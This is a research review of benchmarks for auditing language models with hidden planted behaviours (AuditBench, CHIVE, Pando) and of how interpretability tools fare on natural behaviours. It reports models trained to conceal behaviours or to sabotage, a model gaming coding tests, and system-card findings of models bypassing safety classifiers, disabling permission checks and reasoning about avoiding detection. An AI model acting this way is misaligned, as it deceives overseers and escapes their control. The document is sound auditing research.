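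Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target, document models with the weaker training against confession. On the hardest type, transcript models with the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%. The agent, the tools, the original Llama model and the 14 behaviours were the same for both types, so the 29-point gap comes from how the researchers built the targets.

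The use of documents may not fully explain the difference in difficulty, because the easiest and hardest types differ in their training against confession as well as in how the researchers planted the behaviour. Half of the transcript data was unrelated to the behaviour, which may have helped to hide it. The training against confession also included conversations that show the behaviour, so the document models had learned from some demonstrations too.

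### Tools that help on one type and hurt on another

With no extra tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all four types. The three best tools used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts, then returned all the target's responses together. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best one had the target continue a piece of raw text instead of replying as an assistant. With it, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models after the weaker training and 82.6% after the stronger. On transcript models, these tools helped much less, and after the stronger training they hardly helped at all.

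The benchmark also includes five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. The table compares average success using one of these tools with success without any extra tool.

| Planted with | Training against confession | Change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Under 1 point |
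| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A team would adopt white-box tools if it tested only on models of the first type, but would drop them if it tested on either type with the stronger training. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 extra tools, including black-box ones, did worse than no tool, and the best added only 2.1 points.

Some of the gain in the first row may come from tuning, because the researchers refined their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training. But six of those 12 were transcript models, and white-box tools made almost no difference on that type.

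Some tools also helped much more with individual behaviours than the averages suggest. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when a user mentions specific legislation. On the document model with the weaker training, the agent found it in one of 16 runs without extra tools, in eight with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the bulk black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 of 16 each.

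### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. The researchers noticed it because they had also judged each tool's output separately, for instance by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed set of results in a single prompt and asking for ten guesses.

In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text completion tool, the agent never called it. Agents given this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-model behaviours that the bulk version of the tool reliably exposed.

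Other tools distracted the agent. In one condition, it could read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, a separate auditing agent, had held with the target. The summaries helped it find the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the agent questioned targets about a third as often, and it found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs instead of 60. Steering targets towards honesty was worse, because it made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

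The agent also failed to turn clues into hypotheses. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

This makes it harder to tell how much of a score is due to the tool and how much to the agent. A tool that fails with Claude Haiku 4.5 may still give good evidence to an agent that calls it more often and interprets its output better. Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, and stronger agents would probably learn more from the same tools, so the ranking of tools could change even if the tools and targets stayed the same.

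### Side effects of planting

Part of the document models' openness has little to do with the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined smaller versions of the document models, based on Qwen3-14B. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. The team judged 41% of a sample of 300 such leaks to be complete non-sequiturs, given in response to prompts unconnected with AI. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, a model trained to flatter answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of personalised praise.

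About half of the non-sequiturs described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. These make up roughly 3% of all completions (15.2% × 41% × ½), even without counting leaks in response to prompts about AI. If the larger Llama models leak at a similar rate, about three of every 100 completions a tool returns will reveal the hidden behaviour. That would help to explain why bulk text completion works so well on document models and much less well on transcript models.

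In a comment on the note, another team reported a tool designed to find such leaks. It collects many completions and ranks them by how much more likely they are under the planted model than under a reference model. The team says an agent given the top-ranked completions detected AuditBench's behaviours 73% of the time on average, and nearly always on the document models. The team also warns that a future deceptive model would have no such training documents to leak, so this success could mislead people about how good the tool is.

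Arcadia Alignment also argues that planting has damaged the models more generally, but this is less certain. Its examples include a Qwen model that uses its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and had based its main results on the Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that scores on a test of general knowledge had barely fallen. In *AuditBench*'s own check, three Llama models kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions.

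Those three models had been retrained because some of the first Llama models, after finishing a reply, went on to write the user's next message. The researchers found these invented messages in 20.3% of 11,060 agent transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confession, and traced them to an error in the data for that training. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

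*Narrow finetuning is different* explains that we might expect such side effects because training on a narrow dataset does nothing to keep the rest of a model's behaviour intact.

### Why the strength of the behaviour matters

An agent can also find one version of a behaviour more easily because it appears more often. Suppose an agent asks a model ten questions on the right subject. If one planting method makes the behaviour appear in 30% of answers, the agent will see it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a second method makes it appear in 5%, the probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester who compared the two success rates might conclude that the second method hides the behaviour better, when it only makes the behaviour less frequent.

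AuditBench's results are open to this objection. The researchers measured the strength of each behaviour in 50 scenarios per model, but they did not make the four versions equally strong. Every Llama target showed its behaviour more than the original model did, though some behaviours seem faint, at least among the Qwen versions. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened those Qwen versions for how clearly they showed their behaviour compared with the original model, and kept only seven for their experiment in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

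Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference. They planted three harmless behaviours in OLMo2-1B, a small model with public training data, and in Gemma-3-1b, which is about the same size. The behaviours are a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

They planted each behaviour by seven methods. The first three train the model on documents, transcripts or preference pairs. Training on preference pairs, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches the model to favour one of two responses to a prompt. The next three repeat these methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, adds the behaviour during the model's ordinary training instead of afterwards. The full set of 61 models also includes repeats with reshuffled training data and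 some models trained on data from a different source.

To make the models comparable, the researchers had each one answer prompts on the relevant subject and asked a language model to judge which answers showed the behaviour. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a behaviour showed it about equally often. On 435 fresh prompts, nearly every version's rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average.

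The researchers also asked a language model to guess each behaviour from ordinary answers alone. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results. For the remaining models, any success should come from the white-box tools.

### Large differences at the same rate

One tool was the logit lens, applied to the average difference in activations between each model and the model it came from. The table lists how often each OLMo model shows the behaviour and the total probability that the logit lens gives to words related to the behaviour, at the best of three layers.

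| Planting method | Cake, rate | Cake, logit lens | Italian food, rate | Italian food, logit lens | Submarines, rate | Submarines, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 29.7% | 0.03% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 28.5% | 0.07% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 29.0% | 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
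| Transcripts, unmixed | 30.6% | 0.04% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.1% | left out | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.04% | left out | left out |

The submarine models show the largest spread. The logit lens reading is 20 times as high for unmixed transcripts as for integrated DPO, although the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often. A tester with only the transcript model would therefore think much more highly of the logit lens as a tool for finding this behaviour than a tester with only the integrated model.

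The ranking of the planting methods changes with the behaviour. Unmixed transcripts are the easiest to read for submarines but among the hardest for cakes, where documents are the easiest. Many of the low scores are no higher than the noise level, which the researchers estimated by scoring models for behaviours those models didn't have. The integrated model's lead on Italian food could therefore be noise, and the order of the lowest scores means little.

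Activation oracles and steering also gave very different results for different versions of the same behaviour, and the ranking of the versions again changed between behaviours. Switching from OLMo to Gemma left the ranking much the same for Italian food but not for cakes. When Szablewski and colleagues trained submarine models on newly invented prompts and answers rather than ones rewritten from existing datasets, the behaviour was generally harder to read, even when the models showed it at a similar rate.

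Chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences in scores. The researchers trained the OLMo cake models three times with the data in different orders, and the scores varied much less between repeats than between methods. They didn't repeat the training for the other two behaviours, though, and their tools worked poorly on the cake models.

### Planting a behaviour during ordinary training

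Naturally occurring behaviours come from ordinary training, so the integrated models are probably the most realistic of the seven kinds. OLMo's developers had published the roughly 378,000 preference pairs used in one stage of its training. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage after changing or adding less than 2.5% of the pairs. To plant a preference for Italian food, for example, they rewrote the preferred response in about 1.2% of the pairs so that it featured Italian dishes. The model learned this preference along with everything else it would normally learn at that stage.

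Activation oracles averaged 10.8% accuracy on integrated models, compared with 41.1% on trained models as a whole. In this test, the oracle describes the differences in activations on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A language model that hasn't been told the behaviour guesses it from the descriptions, and a judge marks the guess. For every behaviour and base model, the integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score, or very nearly so, with both activation oracles and steering.

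One likely reason is the reference model, the earlier version that the tools compare each target with. For an integrated model, the reference model predates the whole preference stage, so the planted behaviour is one change among many, as a behaviour picked up in chat tuning would be. Auditors of a real model might have no earlier version, and the tools generally did worse without one.

### Students that learn from planted models

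Repeating a whole stage of training is expensive, and few developers publish the data for it. Szablewski and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the answers of another, the teacher. They collected answers from models with the planted behaviour, then trained clean models on those answers until each student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher. Earlier research had found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from unrelated data if both come from the same original model. To avoid this, the researchers trained Gemma students on answers from OLMo teachers and vice versa. They made 96 students in all, some from teachers that had only been instructed, not trained, to show the behaviour.

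With activation oracles, average accuracy fell from 41.1% on trained models to 16.3% on the students of trained teachers. It fell for every behaviour on both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 points. Accuracy on the students also varied with how the teacher was trained. It was 28.9% when the teacher was trained on transcripts, 21.7% when it was trained on documents and 5.6% when it was trained with DPO.

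The researchers suggest that planted models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's normal answers, so it picks up the behaviour without the style. They haven't tested this explanation. Students of ordinary DPO teachers scored 6.0%, below the integrated models' 10.8%, and took far less computation to make. Benchmark developers could therefore add such students as hard test cases.

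### Mixed results on diluting the data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that mixing even a little unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text and got much less consistent results. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles twice, substantially raised it twice and made little difference four times. Logit lens readings showed a moderate tendency to be lower with mixing, and there were too few usable steering results to judge its effect on steering.

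Mixing the distillation data also had uneven effects, lowering accuracy by an average of 17.4 points for students of transcript-trained teachers and raising it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers.

Matching may explain some of the disagreement, since dilution had also weakened the planted beliefs in the earlier experiments. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to make up for dilution. For the cake models trained with DPO, they used 2.5 times as many relevant examples in the mixed version as in the unmixed one to give both about the same rate. But matching can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three earlier models kept most of the belief despite dilution. The two studies also used different tools, behaviours and model sizes. In addition, about 36% of the dataset that Szablewski and colleagues mixed into their transcripts and preference pairs consisted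 of duplicates.

Dilution can also do harm. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a medical question-answering model, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients. Adding general chat data made the model's written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons. With one dataset, for example, the models reasoned in bullet points 11.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the original. The models trained without chat data had almost no readable trace to remove, so Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without another reason.

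### Models that match only on the planted behaviour

Two models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in ways that affect how well interpretability tools work on them. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and describe two cake models with the same rate of false baking facts, one of which repeats itself when asked ordinary questions. Across the 19, the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original model. Its success correlated with the models' general knowledge (0.76) and the quality of their ordinary chat (0.61).

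Planting can therefore distort a test in either direction. Leaked documents make a tool look better than it would on a natural behaviour, and general damage to the model may make it look worse. The correlations don't prove that damage causes the low readings, since a training method could affect both the damage and the readings.

The medical models also don't follow a simple rule. Wang and colleagues had an agent audit 163 of them, all of which showed their bias at or above a set rate. The racial bias was more visible to a white-box tool in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women was less visible in models that had kept more of their chat quality. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients.

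### From another planting method to no planting

Szablewski and colleagues covered only three harmless behaviours, in models with about a billion parameters, which are probably too small for anything as complex as deception. They integrated behaviours into only one stage of training. A language model guessed the behaviours from the tools' output and could not run experiments, so the scores measure the tools more than any agent. AuditBench has larger models, more serious behaviours and an agent that can investigate, but it does not match behaviour across planting methods. Since the two studies have different weaknesses, model size or unequal behaviour alone is unlikely to explain why the planting method matters so much in both.

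Switching planting methods is a small change compared with moving to a behaviour that nobody planted. The behaviour and the original model stay the same, and testers still choose the data to produce that behaviour. If an agent's score doesn't hold when only the planting method changes, separate evidence from naturally occurring behaviours is needed before assuming that it holds for them.

The low scores on integrated and distilled models suggest that natural behaviours will be harder to detect with white-box tools. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be harder still, though they haven't tested this. Some natural behaviours could be easier to detect, because they occur so often that an agent would notice them in ordinary conversation. Testing on many planted versions, as both studies recommend, shows how much a score depends on how the behaviour was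 planted. An agent that does well on all of them deserves more confidence than one tested on a single kind, but someone still created the behaviour in every version deliberately.

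## Tools that helped on planted behaviours tried on natural ones

Tools that read a model's activations have helped auditors find planted behaviours, though in *AuditBench* they helped on only some kinds of target. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried three such tools on behaviours that nobody had planted, the most direct test of transfer so far. They used a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for odd behaviour in everyday conversations and then runs experiments to find what triggers it.

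### How CHIVE gets an answer key

CHIVE starts from prompts, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour appears in at least 30% of the answers, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, and the question stays fixed from then on.

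Opus then works as an agent and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes. It then writes an explanation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support it. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept only investigations with an average score of at least 8. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

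In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns

floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If max is 10 and min is 2, the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of its 30 answers. The agent tried these edits, among others:

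| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that Gemma relies on the names rather than the arithmetic, because "max" and "min" together suggest the two ends of a range. The table supports this well. The agent also considered whether Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, and rejected the idea because Gemma still made the error when asked to look for bugs. But asking halved the error rate, so the agent should not have rejected the idea outright.

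Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use the measured effect of each edit as ground truth instead. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims that fall in between, such as the one about the request to look for bugs. This gap makes chance less likely to produce a wrong label, since the difference between two rates, each based on 30 answers, has a typical sampling error of up to 13 points. The false claims were all plausible enough for the agent to think them worth testing.

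The researchers then removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects they could not reproduce. After this filtering and some balancing of true and false claims, 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma remained, along with 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A second agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and each claim, then gives a probability that the claim is true. It cannot run the edit. This extends the prediction scores for neurons and features to whole behaviours. A tool counts as useful if the agent predicts better with it than from the conversation alone.

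The agent could make up to five calls to one of three tools. With an activation oracle, it could ask questions about a stretch of the conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, it could look up the 15 strongest features at each of 32 tokens. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA), it could get an English description of the activation at each chosen token. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately.

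All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned test models. The four researchers had no obvious reason to make the tools look bad, since all four had worked on activation oracles and three had also worked on NLAs.

The table gives results for Gemma with three models as the predicting agent. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

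| What the agent could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The tools also failed to help when the target was Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers restored all the claims about Gemma that they had filtered out. When they varied the number of tool calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64, Opus's score differed from its score with the conversation alone by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

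Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the conversation already revealed so much that no tool could add anything. In a separate run on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, they kept only the 933 claims the agent had been unsure about, and the tools still didn't help. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without running them.

There seems to have been some room for improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and a much larger Qwen model on about 40,000. On filtered claims, both did about as well as Opus reading the conversation. On unfiltered claims, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. Self-inspection probably doesn't explain this advantage. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on claims about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that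 model predicted its own.

### Why the readings didn't help

The agent did pay attention to the tools. On the random-number error, an NLA reading described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent predict that the parameter names caused the error. Other readings misled it. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's readings at that name were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent decided that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the readings, the agent had noticed that the name appeared only in that default, and it gave the correct claim a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.32 with them.

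Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the NLA readings usually name both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connect the two. They had Opus 4.8 search the readings for any statement that the feature caused the behaviour, and it found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the readings at every token raised the figure to only 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would hardly have helped.

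Weaker hints were common. A judge found some support in the readings for the claimed link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the conversation already contained nearly all of this information, and adding the hints to the agent's prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

The NLA also made the agent more sceptical. It changed the agent's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The agent may have taken the absence of a stated link as evidence that no link existed.

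An auditor of a narrowly fine-tuned model can often succeed without knowing about any link between cause and behaviour. For example, one successful strategy for a model trained to keep a secret word is to list the concepts active just before it replies and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. That strategy cannot explain the random-number error, because the cause and the error are already visible in the prompt and the answer.

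The way an NLA learns may add to the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description only has to identify an activation well enough for the second copy to rebuild it, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description that mentions those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, training wouldn't penalise a description that gave a false purpose instead, unless the new wording pointed to a different activation.

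The evidence for this is indirect. The NLA's developers deleted individual claims from its descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Deleting true claims about the text did more damage than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and invented details were about as common at the end of training as before. The developers didn't test claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones that matter here.

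### How much the result says about transfer

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit, since anyone who can sample the model can make the edit and see what happens. A good score would therefore have limited value, but a bad score still counts against the tool. A tool can only be graded on questions that can be answered another way. This requirement excludes behaviours with no clean edit to test, which are the ones auditors most want help with.

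The natural behaviours are also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model and so be easier for a tool to read. That is a good reason not to extend the result to scheming or deception. But it doesn't explain well why the tools worked on planted behaviours and not on these natural ones, because many planted behaviours, such as keeping a secret word, are just as simple.

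The change of task weakens the inference more. In audits of planted models, the agent has to find out what the behaviour is, whereas in CHIVE it is told the behaviour and a possible cause and has to judge whether that cause produces the behaviour. The comparison therefore changes both the origin of the behaviour and the question. A tool that is good at revealing a hidden topic might do badly on CHIVE's question even with a fine-tuned model. Asking the same kind of question about planted models would separate the effects of the two changes. Without that test, the result is strong evidence that these tools don't help with causal questions about ordinary natural behaviour, but weaker evidence that their success at finding planted behaviours fails to carry over to natural ones.

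Defenders of the tools can also say that CHIVE tests the wrong kind of help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends the oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and many researchers regard activation readings as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had supplied the hypothesis. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before those cases were published, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The models could therefore usually produce the hypotheses without seeing any activations, though the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

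Finally, the predicting agent is only allowed to read, not to run experiments, because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and steering or patching activations would nearly reveal it. Interpretability agents can normally run experiments, and the one that found the cause of the random-number error did so just by editing prompts. The result is therefore evidence against these reading tools, but not against agents that experiment.

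### Agents and tools in real audits

The contrary evidence comes from audits of models before release. In 2025, Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested each on planted targets before using them on its own models. The first agent investigates freely with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. In 13% of runs, it solved the concealment exercise that human teams had attempted. The rate rose to 42% when a further agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. Anthropic had also used that exercise to develop the agent, so even these figures may be too high. The second agent writes tests for a named behaviour, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it.

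The third agent, which had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. Anthropic used it to assess Claude 4, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This is evidence that success on planted behaviours can transfer to natural ones. But nobody knows how many natural behaviours the agent missed, so its success rate on them can't be compared with its 7 out of 10 on planted ones. The finding doesn't conflict with the CHIVE result, because this agent talks to the model instead of reading its activations.

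Anthropic has since tested the whole process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company openly. The pair caught all three and cleared the other two. The researchers infer that the same audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. That inference holds only if planted sabotage looks like natural sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

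Natural behaviours can also be much rarer than planted ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) says that monitoring of internal use found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If an audit triggered such behaviour once in every 10,000 conversations on average, 1,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of showing it at least once. CHIVE doesn't help with these cases either, because it requires a behaviour to appear in at least 30% of answers.

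Activation-reading tools have a mixed record in production. The best case involves a natural behaviour: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA helped researchers find the training data responsible. The NLA had described an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers then confirmed the lead by finding training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. This cause was also the hardest of the four published ones for Opus 4.5 to guess, and the model put it first in only three of ten attempts.

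Most of the other findings are about what a model knew or intended, which is much harder to confirm. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Cards for later models still include such analyses. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes their use in the most recent card.

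Anthropic sometimes backs up an NLA reading with an experiment. It has used NLAs to measure whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The measure moved as expected when researchers steered the model towards or away from this suspicion, or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested, since a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same changes in the same way.

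Even a claim about what a model believes usually implies something about what caused its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues quote a recent card's finding that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it seen doing so as illegitimate. In CHIVE, the tools did not help to predict whether claims of this kind were true. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

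They also point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with an agent that reads only the transcript, which their own result depends on. Without that comparison, readers generally can't tell how much of a finding came from the tool and how much was already visible in what the model wrote.

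## Pando and other attempts at tests that are harder to game

A white-box tool can look useful in an audit when the auditor could have learned just as much by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and introduce a benchmark built to remove it. Pando consists of 720 model organisms that make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. An agent has to work out each rule well enough to predict the model's decisions on new cases.

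### What each design choice blocks

Each model is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma-2-2B that decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each case lists ten facts. Five have two possible values, such as Toyota or BMW, and five are numbers, such as the price. The model's rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that tests between one and four of the facts. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

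The researchers trained the rule into the weights, because a tool could otherwise succeed by picking up a rule written in the prompt. They also drew a new tree for each model so that an agent couldn't recall the answer from a famous example. They kept only models that applied their rule correctly in more than 95% of fresh cases.

Zhong and colleagues trained the models in three groups to control what an agent can learn by asking them. One group learned to give only the decision. Another also learned to state the true reasons for it. The third learned to state false reasons, taken from a second tree that uses none of the same facts, so these models give a confident wrong answer when asked for their reasons.

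In Pando, every method sees the same ten cases with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 reads them, along with the output of one tool, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other cases. One baseline gets only the ten decisions. Another also gets the reasons the model gives when its answer is started with "yes, because" or "no, because". Because the cases are fixed, no tool can gain an advantage from more or better questions. In AuditBench, by contrast, the most successful tools returned answers to as many as 100 extra prompts. But Pando's agents cannot choose their own experiments, so the benchmark tests tools more than skill at investigation.

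Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten cases with their decisions, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Adding W raises the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W gives about Y to someone who already has the rest. If I is zero, the tool cannot improve on the best use of the other evidence. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The limit applies to an ideal reader. A real agent might still benefit from a tool that only draws attention to something it had overlooked in the ten cases.

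### Gradients helped and the other tools did not

The most successful tools used gradients to measure how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Adding up the gradients for the words that state a fact gives that fact an importance score. Relevance patching (RelP) refines this method by changing how the calculation works backwards through the network. The circuit tracer in the table maps how features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

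| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

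Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. RelP beat the first baseline by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and the simple gradient beat it by just under 3. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the circuit tracer ranged from 2.3 points below the baseline to 0.5 above it. Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true, but it did worse than not asking when they were false. A tester who had only the truthful models would therefore have learned little about which tools help when a model's explanations can't be trusted.

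The gradients were better at finding the right facts than these accuracies suggest. For models without trained reasons, Zhong and colleagues used F1 to compare the facts named in the agent's rule with the facts that affected the model's decisions. RelP scored 78.4% and the baseline 61.6%. For rules that test four facts, RelP led by 22.7 points in F1 but only 3.6 in accuracy. A rule of this size is a tree with 15 decision points, and ten examples are too few to work out the condition at each one.

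The researchers then examined what the tools were measuring. For 80 car models, they took each tool's importance scores for the five two-valued facts and calculated how much of the variation depended on whether the rule used the fact. The share was about 56% for RelP, 19% for the simple gradient, and no more than 2.3% for the other tools. In the logit lens scores, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens might, for instance, give the brand a high score whether or not the model used the brand to decide.

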